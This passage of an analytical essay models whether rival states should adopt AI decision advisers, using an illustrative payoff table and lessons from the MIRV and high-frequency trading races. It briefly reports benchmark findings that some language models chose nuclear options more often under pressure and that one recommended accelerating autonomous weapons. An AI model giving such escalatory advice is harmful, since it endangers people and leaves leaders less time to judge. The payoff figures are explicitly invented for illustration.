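Jensen and colleagues did not vary the time available, so they could not test Payne's deadline effect. They did test another kind of pressure by adding sentences to the escalation scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and a nuclear strike was possible. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. As in Payne's tournament, pressure changed some models' behaviour much more than others'.

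The same benchmark gives a reason to expect P to be longer than vendors might promise. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the answer options in random order, and all five replies agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A careful staff would therefore have to ask more than once and work out why the answers differed. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If checking such differences took A's staff another 25 minutes, the adviser would save no time.

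### Machines that act, and people who approve

Before language models could give useful advice, researchers worried mainly about machines that act on their own. In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems on both sides. Players chose how much freedom to give their machines and used those settings to signal resolve. The machines' speed led to unintended escalation. RAND's analysts also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

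A machine that can fire without human approval leaves people no time to consider the shot, whatever W is. When AI only advises, a person still has to approve the action, but that approval may mean little when time is short. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a hypothetical AI system that detects Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the border area between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. With only minutes to reply, the commanders could not verify the report or consult their plans, and might do what the system recommended.

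This is a plausible scenario, not a finding. The West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice even when they had only ten seconds to make their first judgement, so short deadlines do not always make people defer to a machine, at least when they can see the evidence for themselves.

None of these experiments gave human teams an AI adviser and then varied how long they had to decide. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for wargames that work more like scientific experiments, with AI among the players and enough repetition to test the results statistically. Such a game could give AI advisers to half of the teams, vary the length of the warning, and record what each team decided and how many minutes it deliberated. The time saved would benefit teams that used it to check and think, but teams that simply acted sooner would gain no time to think and would give their rivals less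 warning.

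## Putting the estimates into a payoff table for two states

A payoff table can compare the value of a temporary lead with the errors and lost thinking time that remain once the rival has caught up. Nobody has measured these quantities in a common unit, so the numbers below are invented. They can show which quantities matter and how large one would have to be to change a government's decision, but they don't estimate what the United States or China would gain.

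### The model

Suppose states A and B are evenly matched and neither uses AI advisers yet. If A starts first, it gains something over B each month, and B loses the same amount, until B has equivalent advisers and neither is ahead. Each state that uses advisers also gets a joint gain, such as fewer misreadings of the other side, and is harmed by its own advisers' mistakes. It also puts both states at risk, because its errors could start a war and its faster preparations leave the other side less time to think.

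- g is the monthly gain over a rival without the tool, and the rival's monthly loss.
- L is the adoption lag, in months.
- T is the horizon, the number of months the governments look ahead.
- a is the joint gain to a state that uses advisers for the whole of T.
- e is the cost to that state of its own advisers' errors over T.
- h is the cost to each state of the risk that one adopter creates over T.

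A state that adopts late gets a, pays e and creates h in proportion to the months that are left.

In the high-risk case below, g = 1, L = 6, T = 60, a = 2, e = 10 and h = 12. The low-risk case is the same except that e = 1 and h = 2.

| What happens | What A gets | High-risk case | Low-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both adopt at once | a − e − 2h | −32 | −3 |
| A starts, B answers after L months | gL + a − e − h(2 − L/T) | −24.8 | +3.2 |
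| B starts, A answers after L months | −gL + (a − e − h)(1 − L/T) − h | −36 | −8.9 |
| B starts, A never answers | −gT − h | −72 | −62 |
| A starts, B never answers | gT + a − e − h | +40 | +59 |

The −24.8 is the sum of five terms. A gains 6 from being ahead for six months and 2 from the joint gain. It loses 10 through its own errors and 12 through the risk it creates. B then uses advisers for 54 of the 60 months, which lowers A's payoff by another 10.8. When both adopt at once, g has no effect, because neither state is ever ahead.

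A gains from starting only if gL + a − e − h(2 − L/T) is above zero. In the high-risk case it is far below zero, mainly because h counts almost twice, once for A's own advisers and again for those that B adopts in reply. A would gain 40 if B never replied, so A's reason to hold back is that it expects B to follow.

### An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each state must now choose between starting at once and waiting, and that a state that waits will answer if the other starts.

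In the high-risk case, A's best choice depends on B's. If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and −24.8 by starting. If B starts, A gets −36 by waiting and −32 by starting at the same time. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither state can improve on by changing only its own choice: both wait, or both start. Both states prefer the outcome in which both wait, so each will wait if it is confident enough that the other will too.

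In the low-risk case, A does better by starting, whether or not B starts. A gets 3.2 instead of 0 if B waits, and −3 instead of −8.9 if B starts. The same is true for B, so both start and get −3, although both would have got 0 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it after a story about two suspects interrogated separately (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both betray.

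Lower risk produces the dilemma because a six-month lead is worth only 6 points. Even a selfish government has no wish to start if it would lose more than that to errors and shared risk. Smaller losses make the lead tempting, but the small harms that remain after both governments have adopted still leave both worse off.

Other numbers would remove the conflict. If a were greater than e + 2h, both states would be better off with advisers, and there would be no reason to restrain their use. If gT + a − e − h were below zero, neither state would want advisers, even against a rival that had them.

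### What a shorter lag changes

In the high-risk case, each month taken off the lag lowers the starter's payoff by 1.2 points, of which 1 is for the lost month of lead and 0.2 is for the extra month of risk from B's advisers. With a lag of three months instead of six, A would get −28.4 by starting. To gain from starting, A would need a lag of about 27 months in the high-risk case and about three months in the low-risk case.

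For advice to national leaders, the lasting lead is probably a few months, so there is no reason to start under the high-risk numbers. For whole armies, the answer is less certain. The middle estimate of the American lead, about a year and a half, gives a payoff of −10.4. But the longest estimate exceeds the five-year horizon, and starting would be worthwhile with a lead that long.

A shorter lag does not change the payoff from never following, which stays at −72 because L does not appear in −gT − h. L also does not affect whether following is worthwhile, which depends only on whether gT + a − e − h is above zero. The reply that gains cancel is correct that rival adoption shrinks the reward for going first, but a state that expects its rival to go first still has a strong reason to follow.

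Whether A should start depends on the probability q that it assigns to B starting at once. A's average payoff is −36q if it waits and −24.8(1 − q) − 32q if it starts, so starting is better only if q is above 86%. If A could not follow later, perhaps because a law forbade it or because its staff would need years to learn, waiting would give −72q, and A should start if q is above 38%. Cutting the lag to three months raises these thresholds only to 93% and 42%.

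In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a race to build it is a trust dilemma, because it could lead to war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. The threshold in the high-risk case is 14% if A can follow quickly and 62% if it cannot, so their optimism about trust depends partly on how much a state loses if it holds back and its rival races.

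### How other models treat shared risk

Most published models concern the development of superintelligence or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human work. One side usually wins permanently in these models. A contest over advisers has no permanent winner, so the models' structure is more useful here than their numbers.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model, describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and the lower its safety, the more likely a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how bad a rival's success would be compared with a disaster.

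If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ divided by enmity times the number of teams, capped at 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at full enmity and zero at half that. With five teams at full enmity, it is 80%. The model supports the idea that a smaller prize for winning makes competitors more careful, and a shorter lag has the same effect in the payoff table. But the teams choose only how carefully to race, so the model cannot show when they would rather wait for each other.

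Abraham and colleagues give two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a larger reward than the second, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. Suppose the rewards are 100 and 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. A country that accelerates against a rival that keeps to the baseline raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16 points. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, they face the assurance game above, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game.

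Abraham and colleagues count c once, however many countries accelerate. In their model, a country whose rival is already accelerating therefore adds no risk by accelerating too, and should always do so. In the payoff table, each adopter adds its own h, so restraint can be the best reply even to a rival with advisers if h is large enough. With the other high-risk numbers unchanged, h would have to exceed 52.

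Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the opposite idea furthest, arguing that once a race is under way, a catastrophe that would hit everyone doesn't affect whether a player goes or waits. Each player faces it either way, so making it worse deters no one. This partly holds in the payoff table. If B has started, A suffers B's h of 12 whether or not it responds, so that 12 can't affect A's choice. But the risk from A's own advisers still matters to that choice, because A can avoid creating it. Tan's result therefore fits a danger that one racer creates in full by itself better than one that both states' advisory systems add to.

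The table adds the two states' risks together, which assumes that the second adopter adds as much risk as the first. By the earlier test for joint errors, this holds only if a joint error is exactly twice as bad as a lone one. If it is worse than that, the second adopter adds more than h, which makes answering less attractive, and if it is less bad, the second adopter adds less than h.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be to make a state pause, one if its rival also pauses and one if its rival races. They assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas put the thresholds at about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning safely. Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust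 game. If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

They also consider unequal states, which the payoff table leaves out. In one of their scenarios the leading state pauses, since it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it. The payoff table would instead give the leader more reason to start, because its rival would need longer to catch up. The results differ because the table counts a gain for every month a state is ahead, whereas a state certain to win a single prize gains nothing by hurrying.

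*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, offers a simpler rule for superintelligence. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, then under this rule the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control is below 10% and a stag hunt when it is above 10%.

Governments will also face the choice more than once, as new models replace old ones. Abraham and colleagues point out that in a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, the threat of future racing can sustain restraint if both sides care enough about the future. Suppose the low-risk case recurred every five years, and a state that started once could expect both to start in every later period. It would gain 3.2 points now and lose 3 in each later period. Restraint would hold if governments valued a point in the next period at more than about 52% of a point today. Many leaders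 will be out of office by then and may value it less.

Repeated play does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each choose to sabotage the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate over time.

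### A short lead used decisively

The payoff table assumes that a lead is worth the same amount every month and nothing once it ends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the forum post quotes, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". If a state can use a six-month lead to win something it will keep, the rival's later adoption comes too late to prevent that gain.

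To include this, suppose the starter has some chance of winning a lasting prize during the lag, with a gain of 100 for the starter and a loss of 100 for the rival. In the high-risk case, a chance of about 25% makes starting better than waiting even if the rival waits, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Even at 10%, A gets −14.8 by starting against a waiting rival and −46 by waiting against one that starts, so it should start if it thinks B is more than 51% likely to start. Without the prize, that threshold is 86%.

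Whether such chances are realistic depends on what the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz adds that being much stronger is not enough for a state to impose its will, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. A lead that is not decisive could also leave both sides worse off, with stronger weapons and a standoff like the Cold War's.

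*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a continuing dispute. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any lead brief. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

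A state that seems close to a decisive lead may also provoke an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state about to gain such a lead and a rival deciding whether to start a preventive war. The leading state tries to signal that it would not abuse its power, but the rival may attack if it doubts this. The risk of preventive war should therefore reduce the value assigned to the prize.

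World domination is too high a standard for judging AI advisers, though. Better advice might help a state seize a disputed island before its rival can respond, and the rival might decide that retaking it isn't worth it. The decisive-lead objection is strongest for limited gains like this and much weaker for all-out war between nuclear powers.

### Adoption that goes unnoticed

B can respond to A's adviser only after detecting it, which is hard if the adviser runs on a secret network. Any delay in detection adds to B's lag. In the high-risk case, starting would become worthwhile if B took about 21 months to notice, on top of the usual six-month lag. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of future racing might sustain restraint, but secrecy weakens that threat.

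Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse this problem for two AI companies and suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of safety research. At low risk, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping to a safe pace can both be equilibria. At high risk, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

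The model then allows each company to hide its progress for a fixed time. At intermediate risk, both companies keep to the safe pace only if that time is short enough. Otherwise, a company that races in secret builds a lead that its rival cannot undo, even by racing as soon as it finds out. At high risk, both can keep to the safe pace however long the delay, because the danger deters them from racing.

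The outcome depends on trust as well as detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies can stop for good, but each fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. Faster detection can do harm at first, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. When detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

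Armstrong and colleagues found that with two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability and so can judge whether cutting corners could win the race. The results here differ because the information is about whether a rival has kept its promise, and seeing that it has makes it safer to keep yours. A government that wants restraint to last should therefore care more about evidence of what its rival is using than about how good the rival's models are.

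### Leaders who value rank above safety

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. The formula does not include safety, so a state that slows down while its rival continues always loses, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma however large the danger is.

The payoff table can include a milder version, in which A's leaders care about their own payoff minus ψ times B's. In the high-risk case, if A starts and B answers, A gets −24.8 and B gets −36, so A's leaders value the result at −24.8 + 36ψ. They would start if ψ were above about 0.69, that is, if they would give up 0.69 points of their own to make the rival lose one. If ψ were 1, they would consider both states losing 32 no worse than both losing nothing.

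That assumes a lot of spite, because g already includes the practical benefits of being ahead, such as safety from attack and a stronger bargaining position. But leaders may value national prestige for its own sake, and better evidence about the risks would not necessarily change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues mention a more extreme attitude, in which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leave it out of their model.

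### Disagreement over the shared risk

A and B may also disagree about h. Suppose both accept that e is 1, but A thinks h is 12 and B thinks it is 2. B believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it starts. A believes starting is a mistake for both, but if it expects B to start, it will start too, because it expects −23 from doing so and −27.9 from answering later. One government's low estimate is therefore enough to begin a race that the other thinks far too dangerous, and if A is right about h, both lose 23.

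With these numbers, a government's choice changes when h passes about 3.7. Governments could easily fall on different sides of that threshold. Two plausible estimates of how often officials follow wrong advice produced a seventyfold difference in how often both states would act on a shared error. Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the danger they perceive, but their paper leaves the effects of differing beliefs to later work.

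Costs that a state bears alone deter it more firmly. In the high-risk case, e is 10, while a six-month lead and the joint gain are worth 8 together, so a government that thought h was zero would still lose 2 by starting. Evidence that AI advisers harm the state that uses them could do more to prevent a race than evidence of equal harm to both, provided each government believes it.

Governments might ask their AI advisers to settle the question, but different models may give different answers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models chose more extreme policies than people did in a simplified AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) had models play an adviser to a defence minister deciding whether to accept a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. In this prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended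 the limit. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that a government's choice of model could influence whether it joins a race.

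## Checking the result against two earlier races

The payoff table uses invented numbers, but two real races offer evidence of what a lead was worth and what remained once rivals caught up. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union fitted many of their missiles with several independently aimed nuclear warheads. Since the 2000s, trading firms have competed to react to price changes a few millionths of a second before one another. The missile race had the same kind of players and stakes as a contest over AI advisers. The trading race had much smaller stakes, but economists could measure it.

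### What the United States expected from MIRVs

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) allows one missile to send warheads to several widely separated targets. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, defended it before a House subcommittee in the summer of 1969 (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles*, 1969). He feared that one Soviet defensive explosion could destroy several warheads travelling close together. MIRVs would spread them out so that the United States could still retaliate after an attack, which Foster considered stabilising.

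MIRVs were also a cheap way to get ahead. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, and MIRVs could double or triple the warheads on them without new silos. Time predicted in *Busload of Megatons* that the total number of warheads on land and at sea would rise from 2,700 to more than 8,000 by the mid-1970s. Drawing on American archives, Kieninger writes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) that President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to recover the nuclear superiority that the Soviet build-up had eroded. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700.

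Foster's benefit was partly a joint gain, since neither side wants to start a war it expects to end in retaliation. The lead in warheads was a relative gain and depended on how quickly the Soviet Union could follow.

### Why several warheads reward striking first

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos. It then has no missiles left, while its victim has 500.

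If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo by firing 667 missiles. It destroys all 1,000 and keeps 333 of its own. In general, if each missile carries m warheads and destroying a silo takes k warheads, each missile fired removes m/k enemy missiles. Striking first improves the attacker's position when m is greater than k, and each side knows the same is true for its rival.

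The warheads also have to be accurate, and early MIRVs were not accurate enough to make such an attack reliable. Missiles on submarines would have survived it, so a first strike would still have been extremely dangerous for the attacker. But a government that expected to lose its silos had a reason to fire on warning, before it could be sure that an attack was real. MIRVs could therefore reduce deliberation time even though they did not make missiles fly faster.

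### The case for a ban and the case against it

In 1967 the State Department and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed MIRVs because they foresaw that an American capability would force the Soviet Union to develop one too.

In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum written before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks resumed in April 1970, Ronald Spiers (1970) expected the United States to pull ahead in the early 1970s. Later in the decade the Soviets could exploit their largest missile, which had seven times the payload of the American Minuteman. By 1980 they might have 4,600 warheads, 3,300 of them able to destroy hardened silos. His argument about missiles matches the reply that gains cancel, because he expected each side to then build more to protect its deterrent, at high cost and "with no gain in security".

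Gerard Smith, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already proposed a remedy in 1969, called "Stop Where We Are". Both countries would freeze the number of missile launchers they had and give up MIRVs and missile defences. Nixon forbade Smith to propose the plan to the Soviets.

Opponents of a MIRV ban argued that the United States could not verify it. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". Pentagon officials also worried that the Soviets might secretly turn their air-defence missiles into missile defences, which the United States would need MIRVs to overcome. Kissinger valued MIRVs as a way to offset the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviet Union was deploying each year, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs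 and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009).

Supporters of a ban answered that it should cover flight tests, which each side could observe from a distance. Neither government was likely to rely on a MIRV it had not tested. Witnesses told the House subcommittee that the Soviets might cheat by releasing only one warhead during a test, launching from deep inside their territory, or hiding a test in clouds of radar-reflecting chaff. Spiers proposed to make cheating harder by confining permitted launches to agreed ranges and requiring each side to announce them beforehand.

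A test ban had to come before either side had tested enough to trust its MIRVs, because the other would then have to assume that it was deploying them. In October 1969, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs called that threshold the "point of no return" and found no firm evidence that either side had reached it. The subcommittee wanted the United States to negotiate a reciprocal freeze urgently but rejected giving up MIRVs unilaterally.

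### Offers that each side could expect the other to refuse

In April 1970 the American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections but no ban on production. This would have stopped Soviet tests when the United States had nearly finished its own. The Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on production and deployment, with no inspections and no ban on testing, which would have let the Soviets catch up in testing while the Americans kept their new missiles out of service.

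Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger added inspections to make sure Moscow would refuse, while satisfying a Congress that wanted a ban. Nixon certainly saw inspections as something to trade. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, he says the United States should raise the subject and "if you give it away get something for it". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning a weapon that only the Americans had.

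An official advisory committee under John McCloy made another attempt to limit MIRVs on 1 December 1970. McCloy told Nixon that inspections would add little to American confidence, and that the United States had never offered a flight-test ban without them. He proposed a standstill in which the Soviets would stop testing and the Americans would limit deployment while the two governments negotiated. He warned that otherwise Soviet MIRVs would put the whole Minuteman force at risk, and the United States would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on replacements, rely on bombers and submarines alone, or adopt a policy of launching on warning.

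Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that Soviet interest in a ban seemed to be a formality. He also thought the Soviets might already have begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads.

According to the OSD Historical Office's history of the Pentagon, the agreements Nixon signed in Moscow in May 1972 limited each country to two ABM sites with 100 interceptors each, but did not limit MIRVs or the number of warheads. The ABM limits removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but the MIRVs stayed in place.

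### How long the lead lasted

The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. In a chapter of Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016), *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long date the first land-based deployment to 1970 and the first submarine deployment to 1971. Kieninger puts the first deployment in 1971 or 1972. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, so it trailed the United States by about five years in testing and two to four years in deployment. The Soviets then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force.

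Kissinger changed his mind before the first Soviet MIRVs were in service. In March 1973 he told his chief negotiator that equal numbers of MIRVs would not help the United States, because they would create "a first strike world again". That May he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left only the United States with a working version. Brezhnev refused. In private, Kissinger called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

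In November 1974 the two sides agreed in outline to a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each. Soon afterwards, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully." But according to Arms Control Wonk, he had sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 explaining how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American silos.

Removing the weapons took far longer than deploying them. The START II treaty, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Russia ratified it in 2000 on conditions that included preserving the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia renounced START II the next day, and the ban never took effect.

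The Obama administration decided in 2010 to leave only one warhead on each American land-based missile, whatever Russia did. The official reason, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, was to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first". The United States gave up little, because it kept MIRVs on its submarines. Other countries did not follow. Peterson (2016), in *The Second Coming of MIRVs*, observed that the trend in Asia was the opposite, and China had by then put multiple warheads on some of its missiles.

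### Whether a ban could have worked

Green and Long defend the American decision. They argue that without MIRVs the nuclear balance would have appeared to favour Moscow, which might have unsettled American allies and encouraged Soviet coercion. American leaders also saw military value in being able to destroy Soviet silos, including in a limited nuclear war.

In another chapter of the same book, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin give the desire for parity with the United States as the first reason for Soviet MIRVs. They believe an early limit would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous. If they are right, the American programme helped cause the Soviet programme it was supposed to outpace.

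Nobody can show that Moscow would have accepted a test ban, since Washington never offered one without inspections. The objection about verification is weaker, because until American testing ended in the summer of 1970, the United States could have watched for Soviet flight tests and resumed its own programme if it saw any. After that, the Soviets had little reason to accept a ban that would have left only the United States with tested MIRVs. The history therefore supports an early reciprocal limit much better than a unilateral one. If the United States had given up MIRVs alone, the Soviets, with their larger missiles, might well have deployed them anyway.

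The payoff table can reproduce both the decision on MIRVs and the regret that followed. With the high-risk numbers and a four-year lag before the rival follows, starting gains 25.6 points over the table's five-year horizon. Over ten years, with the joint gain and both kinds of harm doubled to match, starting loses 6.4 points. Kissinger defended MIRVs to senators in June 1972 by saying that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the new agreement on offensive missiles.

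### A race measured in millionths of a second

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. Many of their opportunities come from assets whose prices should move together. For example, contracts on the future value of the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, while a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the price rises in Chicago, anyone still offering the fund at the old price is selling too cheaply, and the first trader to accept that offer makes a nearly riskless profit.

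Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied this pair of markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds by 2011. The typical profit per opportunity hardly changed, and the number of opportunities depended on how much prices were moving, not on how fast the traders were. Greater speed changed who could win the money but did not reduce the amount available.

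Firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 a company opened a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. By the time the paper appeared, microwave links had cut it to about 8, so a firm that had paid for the cable was now too slow.

The race harms other investors even when every firm is equally fast. Suppose one firm has posted an offer to sell and five others are watching. When news makes the offer too cheap, the seller tries to cancel it and the other five try to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so with equal speeds the seller is first only one time in six. It expects to lose money the other five times, so it protects itself by offering everyone worse prices. If all six firms double their speed, the odds do not change.

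Ordinary trading records show only the winner of each race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021; journal version 2022) also identifies the losers. It uses 2.2 billion messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

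Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), in which light travels two or three kilometres. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). Aquilina and colleagues estimated that, across all trading, races acted like a tax of 0.5 basis points, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets. They extrapolated this figure from one exchange in one autumn, so it is much less certain than the London measurements.

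### How batch auctions remove the reward for speed

Budish and colleagues proposed changing the rules of the exchange instead of restricting traders' technology. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price.

Suppose a firm is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.05. On an ordinary exchange, the first buyer to react gets them for £10.00. In a batch auction, the seller usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't cancel in time, several buyers compete for the shares, and because a bid of £10.01 loses to one of £10.02, they push the price up to about £10.05. The seller then receives the money that would otherwise have gone to the fastest buyer.

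Being slightly faster helps only if the news arrives so close to the end of an interval that only the faster firm can get its order in. With an advantage of 10 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, this happens with one piece of news in 10,000, so a firm would have little reason to pay for a new cable.

Defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and shares easier to trade, as Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. That is a good argument against banning fast computers, but batch auctions would let firms keep them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that batching would let investors trade larger amounts without moving the price, which should make small, sudden crashes less likely.

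Other objections concern the switch to batching. Traders would have to wait for a price, and someone who needed to trade in two markets at once might complete one trade and miss the other. Exchanges also sell fast connections, so they profit from the race. If only one exchange adopted batching, it might lose customers to the others, where the races could continue. A unilateral limit can therefore fail even when almost every investor would benefit from a general one.

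### What carries over to AI advisers

| | MIRVs | High-frequency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Two to four years between deployments | A few years at most for a faster link, and microseconds within a race |
| Relative gain | More warheads than the rival | About half a tick for each race won |
| Joint gain | Surer retaliation, until the ABM Treaty limited missile defences | Prices in different markets agree sooner |
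| Lasting harm | More reason to strike first or to fire on warning | Dearer trading and repeated spending on speed |

In both races the harm outlasted the lead, as we would expect from the reply that gains cancel out. But traders kept paying to be first even as leads shrank to microseconds, because whoever arrived first took the whole profit. In a similar contest between states, such as one to occupy a disputed island, shrinking leads are no reason to expect less racing.

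The remedy for the trading race does not transfer easily to states. An exchange can impose batching on all its traders because it carries out their orders, so no trader can complete a trade early. States carry out their own decisions, and no authority can make them wait. They have to agree on a limit, and in 1970 each superpower preferred one that suited the stage its own programme had reached.

Verification would also be harder than it was for MIRVs. Warheads were difficult to count once they were inside a missile, but flight tests took years and were visible from far away. A state can test an AI adviser on its own computers, and its rival may never learn when it has passed the point of no return. Later arms treaties solved part of the counting problem by letting inspectors examine individual missiles. But an inspector who found a language model on a military network would still not know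 whether officers used it to summarise reports or to rank targets.

States have one reason for restraint that traders lack, which is that they would suffer from a war their own advisers helped to cause. Investors outside the race pay much of the cost of high-frequency trading, so each firm can ignore most of the harm it does. A large enough shared risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if both governments recognise it in time. Kissinger had described the danger to Nixon by July 1970 but did not try to stop Soviet MIRVs until 1973.

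## Choosing between no limit, a unilateral limit and a reciprocal limit

A government can use the payoff table to choose a limit without knowing any of the quantities exactly. It has to compare the harm AI advisers do with both the joint gain from them (a) and the cost of lagging behind a rival for the whole period (gT). The harm consists of the cost of errors by a state's own advisers (e) and the risk that each state's advisers create for both states (h).

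### Three rules

- If a is greater than e + 2h, both states are better off with advisers than without them, and neither should limit them.
- If e + h is greater than gT + a, a state does better without advisers even if its rival uses them throughout. It should adopt a unilateral limit.
- Otherwise, both states would be better off if neither had advisers, but neither would want to go without them alone. They need a reciprocal limit.

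The second rule counts h only once because the rival's advisers endanger both states either way.

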